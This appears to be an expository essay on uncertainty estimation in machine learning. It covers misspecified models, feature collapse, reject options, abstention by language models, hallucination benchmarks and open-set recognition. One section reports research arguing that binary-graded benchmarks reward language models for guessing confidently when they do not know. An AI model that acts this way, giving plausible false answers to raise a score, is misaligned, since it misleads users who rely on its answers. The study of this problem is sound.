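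The method also requires the observer to recognise a new kind as new. The birdwatcher can do this without knowing the bird's name or where it came from, so the method can work for a constructible concept if its instances look different from everything already on the list. It fails for an unrepresentable factor. If the camera that records only brightness sorts 1,000 paint samples into ten levels, with about 100 samples in each, no level appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0%. Even if the next ten samples are all colours nobody has photographed before, the camera will put each in one of the same ten levels, and the estimate will stay at 0%.

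### Drivers and mechanics with an incomplete list

People often have no such record and must judge how much a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint, reports a 1978 study of how well they do this, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. The researchers showed college students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, then asked them to imagine 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start and divide the delays among the causes. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams each missing three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

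Someone who allowed properly for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The last column below shows the total share that people with the full diagram gave to those branches and to "all other problems".

| Group | People | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
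| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But with the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, though, and both mechanics and students fell far short of moving the full share.

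Students whose diagram left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches kept roughly the same ratios among the remaining causes. They gave the battery 1.40 times as much probability as the fuel system, compared with 1.37 times in the full diagram. This is close to what reverse Bayesianism would require when causes are added rather than removed, but the students still gave far too little probability to the catch-all. The pattern didn't hold for the other shortened diagram, where the ratio of starting to ignition problems fell from 1.35 to 1.04.

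A second study repeated the main result and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. People also judged a branch more important when Fischhoff and colleagues presented it as two, although dividing a cause into parts shouldn't change its total importance.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found the same shortfall and tested three explanations for it. People might not think of causes the diagram leaves out, might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or might trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes. They found broad support for the first explanation, and uncertainty about the branches added to the problem.

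The missing causes in these experiments were familiar. A mechanic knows what an ignition system is and would have needed only a one-word reminder to think of it. Of the three conditions, this is closest to missing information, and it is a mild case. The experiments did not test constructible concepts or unrepresentable factors. If experienced mechanics reserve too little probability for faults they have repaired many times, there is little reason to expect people to reserve enough for causes they have no concept of, but that would need to be tested separately.

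## Why can standard uncertainty estimates miss a factor the model does not represent?

The mechanics needed only a reminder, but a reminder would not help the second lamp program, because the switch's position never reaches its internal state. Therefore, no uncertainty score computed from that state can reflect the switch's position.

### Same internal state, same score

Let x be everything a model receives and h(x) its internal state. An uncertainty score is the result of some calculation g on that state, so it equals g(h(x)). Take two situations, a and b, that differ only in a factor F. If the internal state is the same in both, so is the score:

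h(a) = h(b), therefore g(h(a)) = g(h(b)).

The argument holds for any g, whether it is the model's highest probability, the output of a second network that reads the model's state, or a sentence such as "I may be missing something." If the model chooses its words partly at random, each sentence is still equally likely in a and b. In a test where every case with F has a partner that differs only in F, the score's AUROC is exactly 0.5.

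The lamp program's internal state would be the same if a coin decided, so its score can't even indicate that there is a switch.

The argument holds only if h includes everything the score uses. For a group of networks, h is all their internal states together, so the argument doesn't apply if even one network responds to F. The states must also match exactly. If they differ slightly, a score may carry some information about F, but never more than the states do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to image classifiers.

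*Exactness at Inference* (2026) claims more broadly that no uncertainty estimator added to a finished network can supply limits missing from the network's hypothesis space. The invariance argument doesn't establish this, because a separate detector with its own access to the input could still respond to information the network discarded.

A model can also get indirect evidence that it is missing something, because the missing factor may affect things the model does observe. If the switch also turned on a heater, the room would be warmer on lit days and the program could learn to use the temperature. But a warm spring would then mislead it, because it would be tracking the heat.

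Outcomes may contradict the forecasts, as they would if the switch were up more often next year. But this evidence appears only after some forecasts have already been wrong, and it never appears if the switch is still up half the time.

A model may also have evidence that cases of a certain type often depend on factors it doesn't represent. For example, a program that scores loan applications might have a record of scoring self-employed applicants inaccurately. That record would justify a warning on all of their applications, but it wouldn't show which ones the missing factor affects. For a new type of case, there may be no record.

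### What the usual formula measures

Many methods measure uncertainty with entropy, which for a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has 0.97 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Suppose a model spreads its belief over several hypotheses θ, each of which gives its own probabilities for the outcome y. Then

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + I(y; θ).

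The left side is the entropy of the model's prediction, averaged over its hypotheses. The first term on the right, usually called aleatoric uncertainty, is the average uncertainty that would remain if the true hypothesis were known. The last term, usually called epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between the outcome and the hypothesis, which measures how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) objects that these terms only estimate how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the estimates can be badly wrong.

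In Bayesian averaging, the hypotheses are possible settings of the model's parameters, weighted by their probability given the data. A deep ensemble replaces these settings with a few networks that share the same design and training data but start from different random points. If four networks give an outcome an average probability of 50%, the mutual information is high when two of them give it 90% and two give it 10%, but zero when all four give it 50%.

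Every version of the second lamp program gives 50%. The formula then becomes 1 = 1 + 0, so all the uncertainty caused by the switch is treated as chance.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that the epistemic term, which measures disagreement between models, vanishes when there is only one model. Its AUROC for detecting underspecified questions is then 0.5, no better than chance. A score based on how much a model's answers vary across possible clarifications of the question still worked with a single model. This was a test of missing information, since a clarification can supply what the question left out.

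### Two wrong hypotheses about a coin

Suppose a gambler considers only two possibilities: a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or with probability 0.6. In fact the coin is fair. She starts with even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. The odds become

2⁵⁰ · (4/7)⁵⁰ = (8/7)⁵⁰,

which is just over 793 to 1 for 0.6. The table gives the entropy formula's terms before and after the tosses. The last row shows how much worse her forecasts are than those of someone who knows that the coin is fair.

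| | Before the tosses | After 50 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of heads | 0.45 | 0.5996 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.993 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Average entropy of each hypothesis | 0.926 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Mutual information ("epistemic") | 0.067 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| Actual excess error per toss | 0.007 bits | 0.029 bits |

Her estimated epistemic uncertainty falls by a factor of about 200, while her actual error quadruples. Her initial estimate was close to the truth because it averaged two wrong hypotheses, and the evidence moved it away. She can calculate every row except the last, which requires the true rate.

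Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a Bayesian's belief then generally concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each observation using that hypothesis. If a coin is fair but the model allows only a 0.6 or 0.3 probability of heads, the divergence is 0.029 bits for 0.6 and 0.126 bits for 0.3, so belief concentrates on 0.6. More data generally doesn't fix this. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds for 0.6 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would be about 10²⁹ to 1. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise classes this error as one that persists even with infinite data and perfectly stable training.

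The gambler could notice the problem by comparing the number of heads with what 0.6 predicts. Fifty heads in 100 flips is about two standard deviations below the expected 60, and 500 in 1,000 is more than six below the expected 600. But Bayes' rule only compares her two hypotheses with each other, so it still favors 0.6 because 0.3 fits even worse.

One remedy Jewson reviews is to weaken the evidence by raising each likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the gambler's odds would be only about 2 to 1 after 100 tosses, but they would be back at 793 to 1 after 1,000, so a fixed power only delays the false certainty.

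Another approach is to allow for error in the model from the start. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) describes prior beliefs that do this, leaving a person unsure of a parameter even when they know the distribution of the data perfectly. How unsure they remain depends on how wrong they expected the model to be. They have to choose the expected error with little help from the data, as the doctor did when she reserved 0.1 for "something else."

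### Errors that the networks share

The gambler's hypothesis space is unrealistically small, but neural networks can make a similar mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on points from a curve that oscillated rapidly on the left, where the points had almost no noise, and was smooth on the right, where the points were noisy. The networks failed to follow the oscillations, yet the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty on the left was low and its aleatoric uncertainty was too high.

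This happens because each network estimates the noise from how far the points lie from its own curve. If the true curve is f and the network's curve is f̂, the best-fitting noise variance is

true noise variance + (f − f̂)².

A network that misses a noiseless curve by 0.5 will estimate a noise variance of 0.25. If the other networks miss it in the same way, their predictions will match, and the whole error will look like random noise.

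Jiménez and colleagues also found that the ensemble's disagreement captured only part of the variation it is supposed to measure. They drew 20 new datasets from the same source and trained networks from ten random starting points on each. The predictions varied more than those of a ten-network ensemble trained on one dataset, where every member had learned from the same accidental features. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

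These networks received the only input that mattered and could in principle have represented the curve, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model cannot represent a factor. It is closest to the case of a constructible concept, except that the networks would have needed better training instead of an explanation.

In a broader test, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods on 13 datasets. They kept the real inputs but generated the outcomes themselves, so they could calculate how uncertain each method should have been. For squared error, the correct epistemic uncertainty is

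variance of the plausible functions + (model's prediction − average of the plausible functions)².

In this test, a function is plausible if it could have produced the training data, even if the model can't represent it. Most methods tracked the variance more closely than the full uncertainty and missed the model's bias. A network too small for its task could be inaccurate and still have low estimated uncertainty. The outcomes depended only on noise and inputs the methods received, so the test didn't cover factors the model can't represent.

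*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) splits a model's expected loss into disagreement, average entropy and grounding, which is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Disagreement and entropy can be calculated from the model's predictions alone. Grounding is missing from standard uncertainty estimates and is hard to add because it generally requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real application.

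### When a network discards part of its input

Researchers call it feature collapse when a factor is present in the input but makes no difference to the network's internal state. Suppose a network learns to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Colour is enough for that, so the network may discard shape. A picture of a red ball would then produce the same internal state as a picture of a ripe tomato.

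Feature collapse is a particular problem for methods that measure how far an input's internal state is from those of the training examples. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a collapsed network can place an unfamiliar input among the familiar ones. The ball would be at no distance from the tomatoes. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows that networks can perform equally well whether or not their features have collapsed, so high accuracy on ordinary test data does not rule out the problem.

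The usual remedy is to make the network preserve distances. If d(x₁, x₂) is the distance between two inputs, the network must satisfy

L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂) ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are fixed positive numbers. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper one stops tiny changes in the input from causing huge changes inside the network.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu et al., 2022) applies this idea in a method called SNGP. The network has residual layers, each of which adds a correction to its input, and spectral normalisation limits how sharply that correction can change. If the correction changes by at most half as much as the input does, two inputs stay at least half as far apart after each layer as they were before it. Ten such layers are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth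 of the original distance, although they may preserve much more. The final layer then gives more uncertain predictions for inputs that land far from the training examples.

According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP matches deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs and needs little more computation than running one network. It was also one of the two methods that came closest to the correct uncertainty in the tests by Wizgall and colleagues. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) offers a more direct safeguard by appending the raw input to the network's internal features, so that two different inputs can't have identical features.

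But a network can preserve a difference and still give it little weight. Spectral normalisation uses ordinary straight-line distance, and Postels and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that a suitable distance is hard to choose for complex data. Measured in pixels, changing a digit on a speed-limit sign alters an image much less than a change in the weather does. The uncertainty estimate may also not reflect the differences that the network preserves. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) warns that even smooth networks can suffer collapse without any increase in their estimated uncertainty if they predict a value and its variance separately.

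Keeping more of the input can also make predictions worse. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), distance limits reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual layers, while training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. But a design that forced a digit classifier to retain colour made it less accurate on digits in new colours. Colour was irrelevant to that task, so the classifier should have discarded it.

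Distance-preserving methods can preserve only differences that are present in the input. The brightness-only camera takes matching pictures of red and green paint, so the distance between them is zero. The lower limit is therefore L₁ · 0 = 0, and a network satisfies it while treating the paints as the same.

### How much a richer hypothesis space helps

Defenders of the standard methods can answer that the gambler's mistake was to consider only two hypotheses. If she had included 0.5 and given all three equal probability, the same 100 tosses would have favoured 0.5 over 0.6 by nearly 8 to 1. If she had spread her belief evenly over every rate from 0 to 1, it would now centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is the right amount of doubt to have after those tosses.

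A model with a large hypothesis space can approach the truth even if that space doesn't contain it exactly. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) describes a model built from decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions. The true function may be a smooth curve that no such tree can match exactly. But the model gives positive probability to trees arbitrarily close to the curve, so with enough data the probability still concentrates around the true function.

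*JUCAL* (2026) makes the same argument for ensembles of models, that with enough flexibility, the effects of the models' own limitations are no longer mistaken for chance. Jiménez and colleagues largely accept this for neural networks, which can approximate almost any function. They worry mainly about bias from limited data and from the restrictions that training places on a network. Flexibility can also make the reported uncertainty better reflect what a learner does not know. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) notes that enlarging the hypothesis space increases a learner's epistemic uncertainty.

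*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It measures how well language models of different sizes predict the next piece of text, and divides the avoidable error into a visible part, which averaging several models removes, and an invisible part, which remains after averaging. Both parts shrank as the models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster. For one model family, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 30% and the invisible part by about 45%. Disagreement among models therefore reveals a larger share of the avoidable error as they grow, although the exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error is unavoidable.

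This result depends on the models differing enough. Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so developers may train one partway and then branch it into several copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that branching halfway through loses about 63% of the disagreement that independent models would show. Copies that differed only in small add-on modules, trained late, disagreed even less. Ensembles built in these ways may therefore miss much of the error that independently trained models would reveal.

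The study examined patterns that larger models can learn from text they already receive. It didn't test whether a model lacked a particular concept. It also couldn't test factors missing from the text, because it defines unavoidable error as the uncertainty that remains given all the text so far. If the next word depends on something the text gives no hint of, the resulting uncertainty counts as unavoidable for a model of any size. Uncertainty caused by the lamp program's switch would also count as unavoidable, even if the program's hypothesis space included every possible function of date and temperature.

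## When should a model decline to answer, and does declining separate the two conditions?

An uncertainty score is useful mainly when somebody acts on it, and the simplest action is to decline the question and pass it to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier should decline. The rule depends only on the probabilities of the known answers, so it suits a program that is unsure among them. Whether it also helps a program that lacks a concept depends on how the missing concept affects those probabilities.

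### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it has an expected cost of

p · 0 + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p.

Declining costs c whatever the truth is. Declining is therefore cheaper when 1 − p > c, which is the same as

p < 1 − c.

If passing a patient's scan to a doctor is a tenth as bad as making a mistake, the program should decline whenever its top probability is below 90%. With only two possible answers, one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the program never declines if passing the scan on is at least half as bad as a mistake.

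A lower c brings fewer errors but also fewer answers. Suppose a program sorts seeds of two equally common kinds, A and B, by length. Let x be a seed's length in millimetres above the average for kind A. For kind A, x has a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at 0 with a variance of 1. For kind B, the curve has the same shape but its centre is at 4. Bayes' rule gives

P(B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − 2))).

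| Cost of declining (c) | Lengths the program declines | Share of seeds answered | Errors among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 100% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.45 to 2.55 | 93.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.85 to 3.15 | 80.3% | 0.1% |

An error-reject curve plots a program's error rate on the cases it answers against the share of cases it declines. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the curve as a common way to show the trade-off between the two. Neither number means much alone, since a program can get its error rate close to zero by answering only the easiest 1% of cases.

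Chow's rule gives the lowest expected loss only if the probabilities are correct. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn against using the rule with probabilities estimated from data, as most are in practice. They recommend choosing the threshold from the classifier's observed error rates instead, but note that the test data must include examples of whatever the model is supposed to reject. Nobody can collect such examples for a concept that nobody has thought of.

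### Ambiguity and novelty

The survey separates two reasons to decline. Ambiguity rejection is for cases where several known answers are about equally likely. Novelty rejection, which Dubuisson and Masson called distance rejection in 1993, is for inputs that resemble nothing the model was trained on.

A seed at x = 2 is ambiguous because each kind has a probability of 50%, so the program declines under Chow's rule for any c below 0.5.

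At x = 10, the probability of A is about e^(−32), or one in 80 trillion, so the program is almost certain that the seed is B. But a B seed that long would be six standard deviations above average. The density of known seeds at that length, meaning the share of them per millimetre, is

½ · (1/√(2π)) · e^(−18) ≈ 0.000000003,

or about 3 in a billion. The object could be a third kind of seed, or a pebble. Chow's rule compares only A with B, and A fits even worse, just as 0.3 fitted the gambler's coin even worse than 0.6 did.

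A density test catches this seed. If the program declines wherever the density is below 0.001, it rejects lengths below −3.25 or above 7.25, but only about 6 in 10,000 ordinary seeds. Many classifiers can't run such a test because, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, a model that learns only to tell the classes apart has, in general, no information about how common an input is.

Now suppose a third kind, C, appears after training. Its lengths have the same distribution as B's, and it differs from B only in colour, which the program doesn't measure. A typical C seed is at x = 4.

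| Seed | Top probability | Density | Decline under Chow's rule (c = 0.1)? | Decline under the density test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 50% | 0.054 | yes | no |
| x = 10 | almost 100% | 0.000000003 | no | yes |
| x = 4, kind C | 99.97% | 0.20 | no | no |

Colour is an unrepresentable factor, and no test on length can find it. The C seed has one of the most common lengths in the training data. If C seeds became as common as each of the other two kinds, the share of seeds around x = 4 would rise from a half to two-thirds. Someone tracking that share might then suspect a new kind, but couldn't tell which seeds belonged to it. With a colour sensor, a density test on length and colour together could flag C seeds before anyone had named them.

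Hendrickx and colleagues classify missing features under ambiguity, along with hypothesis spaces that exclude the truth. This classification fits the second lamp program, which gives 50% because the switch position is missing from its inputs, but not kind C, where a missing feature leaves the program almost certain. The difference comes from the training data, which covered both switch positions but contained no C seeds. A missing feature can therefore lead a program either to decline or to answer confidently.

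### Combining the two tests

The simplest way to combine the two tests is to decline when an input fails either one. This is enough if nobody needs to know why the model declined. But an input can fail both tests, and then the reported reason may depend on which test ran first. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems that apply the tests in a carefully chosen order. Another method fits a separate boundary around each known class, then treats an input outside every boundary as novel and one inside two of them as ambiguous.

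A single rule can also cover both cases if "neither A nor B" joins the list of answers. Suppose a share β of all seeds are of unknown kinds, with a density u at each length, and let m(x) be the density of the known seeds. Then

P(unknown | x) = βu / (βu + (1 − β) · m(x)).

If u is the same at every length, this probability rises exactly where m(x) falls, so a threshold on it is a density test. The program can then apply Chow's rule to the three answers. With β = 1% and u = 1/40, which spreads the unknown seeds evenly over 40 millimetres, each known kind has a probability of 49.8% at x = 2. The program declines to classify that seed because the two kinds tie. At x = 10, "unknown" has a probability of 99.999%. At x = 4, B still has 99.8%.

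This rule is optimal only if β and u are right. The density u corresponds to the chance of a rash given "something else", which the doctor couldn't determine. The even spread is wrong for kind C, but correcting it wouldn't help much. Someone who knew C's exact distribution of lengths, and that 1% of seeds were C, would give every seed at x = 4 a 2% chance of being C. That figure is correct, but it is the same for the B seeds and the C seeds, so it can't distinguish them.

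Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, apply the same idea to systems that make comparisons such as matching a photo against a gallery of known people. The system either names someone or answers "unknown", and either answer can be wrong. If it names someone, the risk is the probability that the photo shows a stranger plus the probability that it shows someone else in the gallery. If it answers "unknown", the risk is the probability that the photo shows someone in the gallery, 1 − P(unknown). When all errors are weighted equally, this risk is the quantity that Chow's rule compares with c.

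They also show why entropy can be a poor substitute. Suppose a gallery has 1,000 people and a photo is equally likely to show either of two of them. The entropy is 1 bit, and naming either person has a 50% chance of being wrong. For a second photo, one person has a probability of 90% and the other 999 share the remaining 10% equally. The entropy is higher, at about 1.47 bits, but naming the most likely person has only a 10% chance of being wrong. A system that sent the highest-entropy photos to a human first would send the second photo before the first, even though it is less likely to get the second one wrong.

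A blurred photo of a known person causes a different problem, because it may resemble nobody in the gallery and lead the system to answer "unknown" with high confidence. Erlygin and colleagues add a penalty for this case, based on the idea that a sharp photo of a stranger points to one particular unlisted face and a blurred one doesn't. Their method was best or joint best at ranking risky decisions on all the image and audio benchmarks they used. With strangers' faces, this tests missing information, since the system can already compare faces and adding a stranger's photo to the gallery would let it recognize them.

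### Do language models decline when their confidence is low?

A language model can decline by answering "I don't know". In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decline in roughly the way Chow's rule prescribes. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. Then they asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

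Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, even after controlling for question difficulty. A curve fitted to each model's choices gave the confidence level at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the other factors tested, such as the question's topic.

To test whether confidence affected abstention, the researchers subtracted Gemma's average internal state on low-confidence questions from its average on high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the model's state made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. The confidence models stated in words also helped predict abstention, although it was worse than the output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

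Every question had a correct option, although the instructions warned that some might not. The model lacked a fact, so the experiment tested missing information. A confidence threshold would not make a model decline in a case like kind C, where its confidence is high.

### Why a model may guess anyway

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing because they award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". ("Hallucination" means a plausible false statement by a language model.) A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is never less than the zero earned by declining. In Chow's terms, declining is penalized as much as an error, so c = 1 and the threshold 1 − c is zero.

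Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 70 if it declines those 30 and about 73 if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine used this kind of all-or-nothing grading. They propose that each question should instead state a confidence target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats declining when

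p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, which is the same as p > t.

This is Chow's rule with t = 1 − c. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the model that guesses would score about 46 while the one that declines would still score 70.

The argument establishes the best strategy under each scoring system. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing in actual models comes from the tests. Kalai and colleagues also give a separate reason to expect false answers before any test has influenced a model. It concerns base models, which have learned only to imitate their training text, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears only once, w the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N the number of examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

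error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the share of training text that the model gives more than a certain probability with the corresponding share of the model's own output. The share s matters because, by Good–Turing estimation, it approximates the chance that the next question has no answer in the training text. A base model imitates how often people answer such questions instead of saying "I don't know", but it has to pick the answer at random.

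For birthdays, w is 364. If 20% of the examples are birthdays mentioned once, N is a billion and δ is zero, the error rate is at least about 19%. If N is only a million, the lower bound drops below 8%. The bound extends an earlier one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which didn't allow for questions or "I don't know" answers.

The bound doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and decline everything else. It would make no errors, but it wouldn't be calibrated in their sense. Later training can also teach a model to decline more often than the people who wrote its training text did.

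The birthday result concerns missing information, because it assumes that the right answer is one of a fixed set. Kalai and colleagues separately discuss models that can't represent a pattern, such as a program that predicts each word from only the two words before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the program's input is "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two beginnings are equally common, it gets at least half of the endings wrong. The program can't represent how the first word of the sentence affects the ending. As with the lamp, the result is a tie, so Chow's rule would lead the program to decline without indicating what was missing.

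### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does give credit for declining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. The current version has dropped questions that had become too easy. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined),

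so it leaves out the questions a model got right and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to the rest.

The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, where effort is how much computation a model may spend on a question. OpenAI's newest models have some of the highest rates. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A year earlier, 51% was among the lowest rates of any model (Artificial Analysis, 2025), but the questions have changed, so the comparison is inexact.

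The hallucination rate can mislead without the share of correct answers. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest share of correct answers, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because that 12% is divided by the 21% of questions it didn't get right. But it answered about 91% of the questions, and only about 13% of those answers were wrong. The net score subtracts one point for an error, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50%, and a model that followed this rule perfectly would still make some errors.

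Artificial Analysis now includes this benchmark among the nine tests in its overall ranking (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for. It attributes part of Gemini 4 Argon's rise in the ranking to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), so a developer can now improve a model's rank by training it to decline.

A low hallucination rate and many correct answers are together good evidence that a model can abstain when it lacks a fact. The benchmark mostly tests missing information. Some of its specialist questions may also depend on concepts a model lacks, but the scoring doesn't separate these from the rest, since "I don't know" earns the same credit whatever the reason.

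We also can't extend the result to missing concepts by assuming that lacking a concept makes a model less confident. A question about an obscure date specifies the fact needed, but many dates seem about equally likely. A question that depends on a missing concept may have one familiar answer that fits well. A model with only Kelvin's physics could decline every question about an obscure date and still confidently put the Sun's age at 20 million years.

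## Can classifiers detect kinds of thing they were never taught?

A program trained to sort photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks will give a photograph of a dog one of those three labels. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from the categories a classifier learned and detecting inputs from any other category. Researchers usually test it by leaving some categories out of training, then using the AUROC to measure how well a score separates pictures of those categories from pictures of the known ones. Out-of-distribution detection is a broader term that also covers familiar things under new conditions, such as scans from another hospital.

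These tests are closer to the case of a missing concept than a quiz about obscure dates is. The classifier has no category for dogs, but it receives the picture of the dog, and more training could add the category. Of the three conditions, this is closest to a constructible concept, except that the classifier would learn from labelled examples instead of an explanation.

### Open space risk

In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the task a formal definition. Their worry was that an ordinary classifier assigns known labels to inputs very far from anything in its training data. They called this danger open space risk, which can be written as a ratio:

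open space risk = (space labelled as known but far from all training examples) / (all space labelled as known).

Suppose the seeds in the length-sorting example can vary over a range of 40 millimetres, and a length counts as far from the training examples if the density of known seeds there is below 0.001. That leaves 10.5 millimetres near the examples. A program that always answers A or B labels all 40 millimetres, so its open space risk is 29.5/40, or 74%. Adding the density test for novelty cuts the risk to zero, but the program would still label a typical seed of kind C as B. A low open space risk means that the program doesn't label inputs unlike the training examples, but a new kind may resemble a known one.

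The definition also leaves open what "far" means, and distance in pixels is often a poor guide.

### OpenMax and better ordinary classifiers

An image classifier computes a score for each category, known as a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(category k) = e^(logit of k) / (sum of e^(logit) over all categories).

Softmax leaves no probability for "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, made room for it with OpenMax, an early deep-learning method that is now mainly of historical interest. It works in five steps:

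1. For each category, average the lists of logits from the training pictures that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those pictures lies from the average, and fit a curve to the largest distances. The curve turns a distance into a probability that a picture is an outlier.
3. For a new picture, find the categories with the highest logits (ten in the main tests). Reduce each of these logits according to how much of an outlier the picture is for that category.
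4. Add up the amounts removed and use the total as the logit of a new category, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the whole list. Decline if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose a network has two categories and gives a picture logits of 10 for shark and 2 for baseball. Softmax gives shark a probability of 99.97%. If the picture is so unlike the training sharks that OpenMax moves 7 of shark's 10 points to "unknown" and leaves baseball's 2 unchanged, "unknown" gets 97.6% and shark 1.8%.

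Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 pictures, of which 15,000 showed unknown categories and 15,000 were artificial images designed to fool networks. It handled 3,450 more pictures correctly than a threshold on the softmax probability did. They also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but the proof measures distance between lists of logits. A new species of shark can produce much the same logits as a known one, and they acknowledge that OpenMax will probably not reject it.

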